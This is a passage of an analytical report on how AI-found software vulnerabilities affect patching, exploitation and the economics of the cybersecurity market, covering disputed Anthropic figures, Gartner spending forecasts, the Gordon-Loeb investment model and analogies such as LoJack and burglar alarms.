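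VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, up from 91.4% in late August. Over the same period, the number of findings reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number confirmed rose by 1,433. New reviews can't account for all the added confirmations, so Anthropic must have reclassified or removed some earlier findings.

The definition of a real flaw is also generous. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers will probably never fix, as Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The service skips the outside review, so these results do not contradict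 the 94.2% figure, but they show how much work unchecked reports can create.

Claude also overstates the severity of flaws. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs it could trace to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the rate is about twice Google's figure for all flaws disclosed in 2026, and two cases are too few to support a conclusion either way. A low rate could also mean that the programme is working, since its purpose is to find flaws before attackers do.

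Each party has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the models and went public in November, so it benefits if people think the models are powerful and good for defence. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers actually use, which is worth more if most newly found flaws are unimportant. Google sells both AI and security services. The maintainers' complaints deserve particular weight because they have less to sell, and both Anthropic and VulnCheck report that maintainers are overloaded.

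### Exploited flaws, attacks and losses

Attackers exploited about 70% more flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025. Yet Martin wrote in late September that nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. Both can be true because the number of exploited flaws can rise without a similar rise in attacks.

The number of exploited flaws can rise while the number of attacks falls. Suppose criminals exploit 10 flaws in one year and use each against 100 organisations, making 1,000 attacks. If they exploit 18 flaws the next year and use each against 55 organisations, the number of exploited flaws rises by 80%, but the number of attacks falls slightly, to 990. Faster patching could produce this pattern by making each exploit useful for a shorter time. Criminals may also switch from other methods, such as stolen passwords, to software flaws without attacking more often.

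The comparison is also difficult because victims may not discover an intrusion for months, so some attacks from the summer would not have been known by September. The record ransomware count for July to September also came out later, although leak sites do not show how the gangs got in.

Losses do not necessarily rise with the number of exploited flaws or attacks. Ransomware gangs named many more victims in 2025 without earning more. The Binance thieves relied mostly on deceiving employees, so neither number would have helped predict that loss.

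AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws, and attackers are using somewhat more of them, but nobody has shown that this has increased what criminals earn.

### Patching in a hurry

Installing every patch immediately would help if attackers need only four days, but a bad patch can itself cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

A series of outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, drew attention to this risk. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or that the failures were linked.

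The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is the only one of these failures officially linked to patching, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. It would be wrong to blame AI for the whole series, but one confirmed case at an agency with expert staff suggests that less capable organisations could have similar trouble.

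The risk of a serious outage grows with the number of patches. If each patch has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one, an organisation that installs 1,000 patches a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that year. With 2,000 patches, the chance is about 18%. Since attackers use so few flaws, most of those patches would not have prevented an attack that year.

An organisation can reduce the risk by quickly patching flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in equipment exposed to the internet, and by testing other patches for longer. Flaws in firewalls and similar equipment made up 14% of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026. This approach is limited because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and an attacker who can automatically turn any patch into an exploit has less reason to be selective.

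A fast patch may also come too late. In September attackers were exploiting zero-days in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage traffic to their networks. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, told customers to look for intruders before installing the patch, because patching does not remove someone who is already inside.

### When defenders cannot repair everything

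Incomplete repair changes the result of the example in which both sides search a program with 100 flaws and each finds any given flaw with probability f. If a typical machine gets repairs for only a share r of the flaws the defender finds, the number the attacker can use is, on average,

100 × f(1 − rf)

If r is below one half, the number of usable flaws rises all the way as f goes from 0 to 1. Better tools on both sides then always help the attacker, and the later advantage for defenders never arrives. The table shows the effect:

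| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All discoveries repaired | 60% repaired | 30% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 | 66 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 70 |

Anthropic's open-source figures suggest that fewer than half of the flaws it reports are repaired. The company had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and maintainers had patched 629 by November 2. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws reported before May 22, they would cover only 39% of the early reports after more than five months. The true repair rate could be somewhat higher, because some reports were duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. But many owners will not have installed the patches, which lowers the rate.

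Firefox is at the other extreme. Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it reported finding, and most copies of the browser update themselves. For software like this, or for a service a company runs on its own servers, r can be close to one, and defenders may well gain the advantage. Prospects are worst for old equipment and for products whose makers copied open-source code years ago and no longer update it.

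The gap will become more dangerous as criminals gain access to better models. A flaw that only Anthropic knows about harms nobody. But in June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. Attackers could then find many of the same flaws before anyone has fixed them.

New software also adds to the backlog. Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software alone, although attackers were known to have used only a handful. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers found dozens of flaws in software built on Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of the others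 were still unfixed.

Some Glasswing partners now use Mythos to check new code before they release it. Fixing flaws at this stage avoids the slowest steps, which are disclosing the flaw, issuing a patch and waiting for busy owners to install it. Checking new code does not help with software already in use, which will take years to repair or replace.

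## Will the market for security grow?

Organisations that cannot repair their software quickly have a reason to pay for other protection, such as a service that watches their networks for intruders. Any one of three predictions that are often made together can be right while the others are wrong: that the security market will grow, that the extra spending will reduce crime, and that today's security companies will receive most of it. Spending could rise without reducing crime if frightened companies buy products that do little. Better protection also may not require more spending, since an excellent defence may come free with a phone.

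### What Gartner expects

The most widely quoted figures come from the research firm Gartner. In July 2025 it put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion for 2024 (Gartner, 2025). In September 2026 it forecast $247.5 billion for 2026 and $372.8 billion for 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*. On those figures, the market would almost double between 2024 and 2030.

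AI-enabled crime seems to have changed this outlook very little. In September 2025, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) projected security spending of $244 billion in 2026. Over the following year, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the number of disclosed flaws rose sharply, but Gartner's figure for 2026 increased by only 1.4%. Expected growth at constant exchange rates went from 11.6% to 12.7%.

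Gartner's September 2026 update raised only one growth rate from the June version. It now expects spending on firewall equipment to grow by 13.4% in 2027, up from 7.8%, because many installed firewalls cannot run post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, and their owners will have to replace them early. The increase adds about $1.1 billion to spending in 2027 and is unrelated to AI. Earlier updates may already have allowed for AI-enabled attacks, so the lack of other increases does not prove that these attacks have no effect on spending.

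Gartner also gives reasons for growth that do not depend on criminals. Companies are moving their systems to the cloud, governments are adding regulations, and defence budgets are rising. Even so, Gartner expects growth to slow to 9.6% a year by 2030.

Gartner's past forecasts have been fairly accurate in dollars but less so in growth rates. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted $212 billion for 2025, close to the $217.7 billion it now reports. But it had expected growth of 15.1%, and the current figures imply about 13%. The dollar forecast was accurate partly because Gartner later raised its estimate for 2024 by $9 billion. A year later, *Sector Overview* (Marsala, 2025) reported that Gartner had cut its expected growth for 2025 from 12.4% to 10.7%. The lower figure now looks too low, though exchange rates may explain some of the difference.

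### Why the totals for AI security differ

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that "AI cybersecurity" would be worth $51.3 billion that year. Most of that is what Gartner calls AI-amplified security, meaning ordinary security products that now have AI built in. In August, Gartner (2026) put the market for "securing AI" at $2.8 billion. This market covers products that protect AI systems, such as a tool that stops staff from giving confidential data to a chatbot.

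| Gartner's category | What it covers | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | The whole market | $247.5bn | $372.8bn |
| AI-amplified security | Existing kinds of product with AI built in | $48.5bn | $204.5bn |
| Securing AI | Products that protect AI systems | $2.8bn | About $16bn |
| AI cybersecurity | Apparently the two AI categories together | $51.3bn | $220.9bn |

Gartner does not describe AI cybersecurity as the sum of the other two, but the numbers match in both years.

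AI-amplified security is a share of the existing market, so it can grow without anybody spending more. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for software that monitors its laptops, and the vendor adds an AI assistant at no charge. Spending on AI-amplified security rises by $100,000, but total spending stays the same. Gartner's figures imply a lot of this relabelling. Software Strategies Blog calculates that spending on products without built-in AI will fall from $198.9 billion in 2026 to $168.4 billion in 2030.

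Spending on securing AI is closer to new demand, because companies had few AI systems to protect until recently. It accounts for roughly $13 billion of the $125 billion that Gartner expects the market to add between 2026 and 2030, or about a tenth.

### How much protection is worth buying

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a company should spend on security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). The company wants to minimise the sum of what it spends, z, and what it can still expect to lose:

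z + L × S(z)

L is the loss from a successful attack, and S(z) is the chance of one after the company has spent z on protection. Each extra dollar reduces that chance by less than the one before, so at some point another dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of what the company would expect to lose with no protection.

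Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $10 million and has a 20% chance of happening each year if the company does nothing. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and the company should spend at most about 37% of that, or $736,000, on protection. The best amount is usually lower and depends on how well the protection works. If the first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack, and halving it again takes another $200,000, one formula that fits is S(z) = 20% ÷ (1 + z/100,000), where z is the number of dollars spent and S(z) is the remaining chance of a successful attack. The company should then spend about $347,000.

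The same formula can show what happens if AI helps attackers, defenders or both:

| Situation | Chance of attack with no protection | Best amount to spend | Chance of attack after spending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $347,000 | 4.5% |
| Threat doubles | 40% | $532,000 | 6.3% |
| Each dollar of protection does twice as much | 20% | $266,000 | 3.2% |
| Both changes | 40% | $397,000 | 4.5% |

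When the threat doubles, the company sensibly spends 53% more on security but still suffers more attacks than before, so the security market can grow while crime rises. When protection improves and the threat stays the same, the company spends 23% less and is safer. If AI helps both sides equally in this sense, spending rises by only 14%.

Better protection can also bring in new customers. At the original effectiveness, a small firm with an expected loss of $50,000 a year should buy nothing, because the first dollar spent would prevent only 50 cents of loss. If protection became four times as effective, the firm should spend about $10,000. Cheap AI tools could therefore lead large companies to spend less and small ones to spend more.

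The 37% limit does not always hold. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed cases in which it would be worth spending half of the expected loss or more. Gordon and Loeb originally counted only the company's own losses, but later extended their model to include harm to others, such as customers whose data is stolen.

The rule is hard to apply to the whole market because nobody can observe how much the world would lose without any protection. If every buyer followed the rule, the $217.7 billion spent on security in 2025 would imply potential losses of at least $590 billion a year. Ransom payments in 2025, at $820 million by Chainalysis' first count, were less than 1/250th of security spending, but companies also spend to prevent spying, fraud and disruption.

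### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Few companies that buy security know how much each dollar of protection reduces their risk, although Gordon and Loeb assumed that they do. If a company goes a year without a successful attack, its new software may have stopped attackers, or nobody may have tried.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when customers cannot judge quality, and Ross Anderson applied the argument to security software in 2001. Suppose half of the products on sale are worth $100,000 a year to a customer and half are worth $20,000, but customers cannot tell which is which. A customer will pay no more than the average, $60,000. If a good product costs $70,000 to supply, its maker loses money and stops selling it. Customers eventually realise that only poor products remain, and the price falls to $20,000.

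The real market has not collapsed in this way, because buyers have some information. They can hire testers to attack their systems, ask other customers, or rely on a well-known brand. Certificates can also help, but only if they are hard to get. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider of online trust seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did not check applicants carefully.

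Victorian lock-makers also struggled to show buyers how secure their products were, and relied on public contests and advertising. Safes were later rated by how many minutes they could resist a break-in, but software has no equally simple measure, partly because attackers keep changing their methods.

A well-known security company can keep growing after a serious failure. CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded airlines in 2024, but the company's revenue rose 28.3% to $1.58 billion in its latest quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Customers may think the software stops enough intruders to be worth the risk, or they may find changing suppliers too much trouble. We can't tell which from revenue alone, so it is a poor measure of how well a product works.

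### Protection that benefits other people

Even a buyer who can judge quality may buy too little security, because much of the benefit can go to others. The clearest evidence comes from LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car.

In a 1998 study, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compared car theft in American cities before and after the arrival of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. In large cities, thefts fell by about one a year for every three transmitters installed. Few of the cars with transmitters would have been stolen in any one year, so most of the prevented thefts must have been of other cars. Thieves stole fewer cars overall because they could not tell which ones had transmitters, and because the signals led police to workshops that dismantled stolen cars. Ayres and Levitt found no sign that thieves switched to other crimes.

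Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack car transmitter benefited society by about 15 times its cost, but that its owner received less than a tenth of the benefit. If a transmitter prevents $1,000 of losses, the owner gains less than $100 and other drivers get the rest. Most people would not pay several hundred dollars for that, so the market stayed much smaller than it should have been.

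The benefit to other drivers depends on thieves not knowing which cars have LoJack. In Mexico, Ford fitted it to every new car of certain models in some states and publicised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in 2013 that thefts of those cars fell by 48%, but that extra thefts in states without the scheme offset about a fifth of the reduction.

Some digital defences work like the hidden transmitter. A decoy computer, for example, makes attacking any machine on the internet slightly riskier, but its owner collects little of the benefit. Bono expects the same problem to discourage companies from sharing information. Customers' purchases may therefore be a poor guide to which spending would reduce crime most, and governments or groups of companies may have to pay for the defences that help everyone.

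### What happened to cyber insurance prices

Insurers know more than most buyers about which protections work, because they pay when those protections fail. As ransomware spread, the price of cyber insurance in America rose by 130% in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh.

Insurers also began to refuse customers who lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication and tested backups. In this case a rise in crime did increase spending on security, since a company might have to buy better protection before it could buy insurance.

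The broker Howden estimated in mid-2025 that cyber-insurance prices had fallen 22% from their 2022 peak, even though ransomware gangs were naming more victims. American insurers had paid out roughly 70 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums in 2020, but less than 50 cents in 2022. Better protection among insured companies probably helped lower prices, but high prices had also attracted more insurers, who then competed for customers. Because competition also lowers prices, the fall does not by itself show that there was less crime.

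The record is consistent with the view that the protections insurers require can reduce losses among companies that have them. It cannot show that crime fell overall, because most small firms have no cyber insurance and gangs may have switched to attacking them. The cyber insurance market is also still small. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated worldwide premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, or 8% of Gartner's estimate of world security spending that year.

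### Guards and burglar alarms

Private security outside computing has a longer history. By 1990 Americans were spending about $52 billion a year on it, compared with $30 billion on public police, according to the Hallcrest report, a study of the industry for the US Justice Department. American crime peaked soon afterwards and then fell for more than two decades, but the number of security guards rose from roughly 800,000 in 1992 to more than 1.1 million in 2023, when the country had about 650,000 police patrol officers.

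Population growth accounts for most of that increase, but falling crime did not cause a matching fall in demand. The criminologists Clifford Shearing and Philip Stenning argued in the 1980s that guarding was growing because more of public life happened on large private properties, such as shopping centres and office complexes, whose owners hire their own guards. On this view, spending depends heavily on how much there is to protect. The same may be true of computer security, since Gartner expects cloud security to be the fastest-growing part of the market.

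Burglar alarms show how an industry can grow by leaving some of its costs to others. American police answered about 36 million alarm calls in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, according to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Between 94% and 98% of the calls were false. Taxpayers, rather than the alarm companies that collected the subscriptions, paid for most of these wasted journeys.

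Large technology companies later made alarms cheaper. In 2018 Ring, a doorbell company Amazon had just bought, began offering professional alarm monitoring for $10 a month, when traditional firms often charged several times as much. The largest traditional firm, ADT, still had about six million customers in 2024. Ring's service limited what ADT could charge, but it also expanded the market, since many of Ring's customers had probably never had a monitored alarm.

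### Which companies are earning the money

Spending on digital security is rising, but growth varies widely between vendors. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* compared the latest quarterly results of 17 publicly traded security companies. Their median revenue growth was 17.3%, higher than the 12.7% Gartner expects for the whole market. This is partly because Gartner's total includes services such as consulting, which grow more slowly than products.

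The 17 companies together earned $2.53 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike accounted for 61% of the increase. Palo Alto Networks' share includes revenue from CyberArk, which it bought in February 2026, so part of its growth came from the acquisition rather than from new customers. The sample covers only about 23% of the market and leaves out Microsoft and Cisco.

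Companies that specialise in managing vulnerabilities did much worse, which is surprising in a year of record disclosures. Gartner expects spending in their segment to grow by 15.7% in 2026. Among the three listed specialists, revenue rose by 11% at Qualys and 9.5% at Tenable, and fell by 2.5% at Rapid7. Spending seems to have grown with the threat, but most of the money did not go to the specialists, probably because larger vendors now include the same function in products their customers already have.

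More mergers are likely. On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a cloud security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares (Scripps News, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler in a $44 billion deal*, 2026). The combined company expects more than $10 billion a year in recurring revenue (Lennon, *CrowdStrike to Acquire Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Deal*, 2026). Customers may like having fewer products to manage, but a supplier that provides most of a company's protection can raise its prices more easily.

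Investors were unsure for much of the year whether AI would help security companies. A fund of security shares fell 15% between January and early April, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 3.4% (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Security shares fell in February when Anthropic added security features to Claude that might compete with vendors' products. They fell again in March on news of an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, although this suggested that customers would need more protection.

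Security shares recovered sharply. By October 12, Fortinet's had risen 142% since January, CrowdStrike's 124% and Palo Alto Networks' 118%, according to *CrowdStrike Is Up 124% in 2026, Fortinet Is Up 142%* (Moadel, 2026). These leading vendors did far better than their industry, as a different security fund was up 52%. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was up 21%.

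Share prices reflect what investors expect these companies to earn, so they are a poor measure of crime. They are also an unreliable guide to the size of the market, because a highly valued company can disappoint its shareholders while its sales grow quickly. In April, even after the fall, CrowdStrike's shares cost 78 times its expected annual earnings. Longer records are also mixed. In late November, Mauck (2026), in *3 Cybersecurity ETFs to Buy and Hold for the Security Spending Boom*, found that three security funds had beaten the S&P 500 over the past year but that one had lagged behind it over five.

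### When protection becomes built-in

The main argument against expecting the market to grow is that successful protection often stops being sold separately. Car owners do not shop for immobilisers, because manufacturers fit them as standard. Similarly, car makers began to build in their own tracking and emergency services, and in 2016 another company bought LoJack for only about $130 million, less than two decades after Ayres and Levitt found its product so valuable.

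Software makers can do this even more cheaply, since an extra copy of a program costs them almost nothing. Websites used to buy the certificates that let browsers set up encrypted connections, often for tens or hundreds of dollars a year. In 2015 a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, began issuing them automatically for free. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% to more than 80% in five years. Other changes contributed, including browser warnings about unencrypted sites, but free certificates removed a cost that had deterred many small sites.

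The history of antivirus software is less clear-cut. Microsoft gave away a basic program from 2009 and built one into Windows 8 in 2012. On iPhones, Apple prevents apps from inspecting one another, so a separate antivirus app can do little. Yet Gartner expects consumers to spend $9 billion on security software in 2026. Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, increased its revenue by 12% in its latest quarter, but it now also sells identity protection and financial services, so its growth does not show that people still want to buy antivirus software.

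Built-in protection may also remain a paid product. Microsoft includes some security in Windows but charges companies for more advanced tools, often within a larger subscription. IDC (2024), another market research firm, listed Microsoft first among the five largest sellers of security products in 2023, which together had nearly 27% of the market. When a platform company takes customers from a specialist, their spending may just move from one vendor to another.

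AI developers could take more of the market by finding flaws before a product is released, as some partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme already do. A company that ships fewer flaws needs less help managing them later. The weak growth of firms that specialise in vulnerabilities is consistent with this, though competition from larger security vendors is a better explanation so far.

The argument is convincing about individual products but much weaker about the market as a whole. Antivirus programs and encryption certificates became free or built-in years ago, but total spending kept rising because companies moved to the cloud, connected more devices and now have AI systems to protect. Gartner's forecast assumes that this will continue, but it could be wrong if AI makes security work much cheaper, particularly in services. Customers will spend $93.5 billion on services in 2026, much of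 it to pay for people's time. If AI halved the price of monitoring a network and customers responded by buying 50% more monitoring, they would spend 25% less on it.
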